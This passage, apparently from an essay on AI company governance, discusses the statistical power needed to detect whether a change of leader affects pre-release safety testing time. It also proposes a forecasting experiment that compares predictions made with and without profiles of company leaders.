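One such comparison would prove little. If testing time typically varies by five days between releases, and each company makes four releases before the change and four after it, the estimate has a standard error of about four days, so a three-day difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about seven similar changes of leader to detect an effect of that size reliably, preferably with causes unrelated to safety, such as illness. Google DeepMind's change in August 2026 is a possible first case, but its delayed model and departing researchers make it a poor one.

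Researchers could run a forecasting experiment without waiting for leaders to leave. One group of forecasters would get information about each company's finances, rivals and legal duties, and a second group would get the same information plus a profile of the leader. If the second group's forecasts were more accurate, the profiles would have helped predict the companies' decisions. In the earlier example, knowing a leader's partisanship improved the Brier score by 0.0025. Detecting an improvement of that size would take about 1,200 independent forecasts, which five companies could provide in six years if each made 40 suitable decisions a year.
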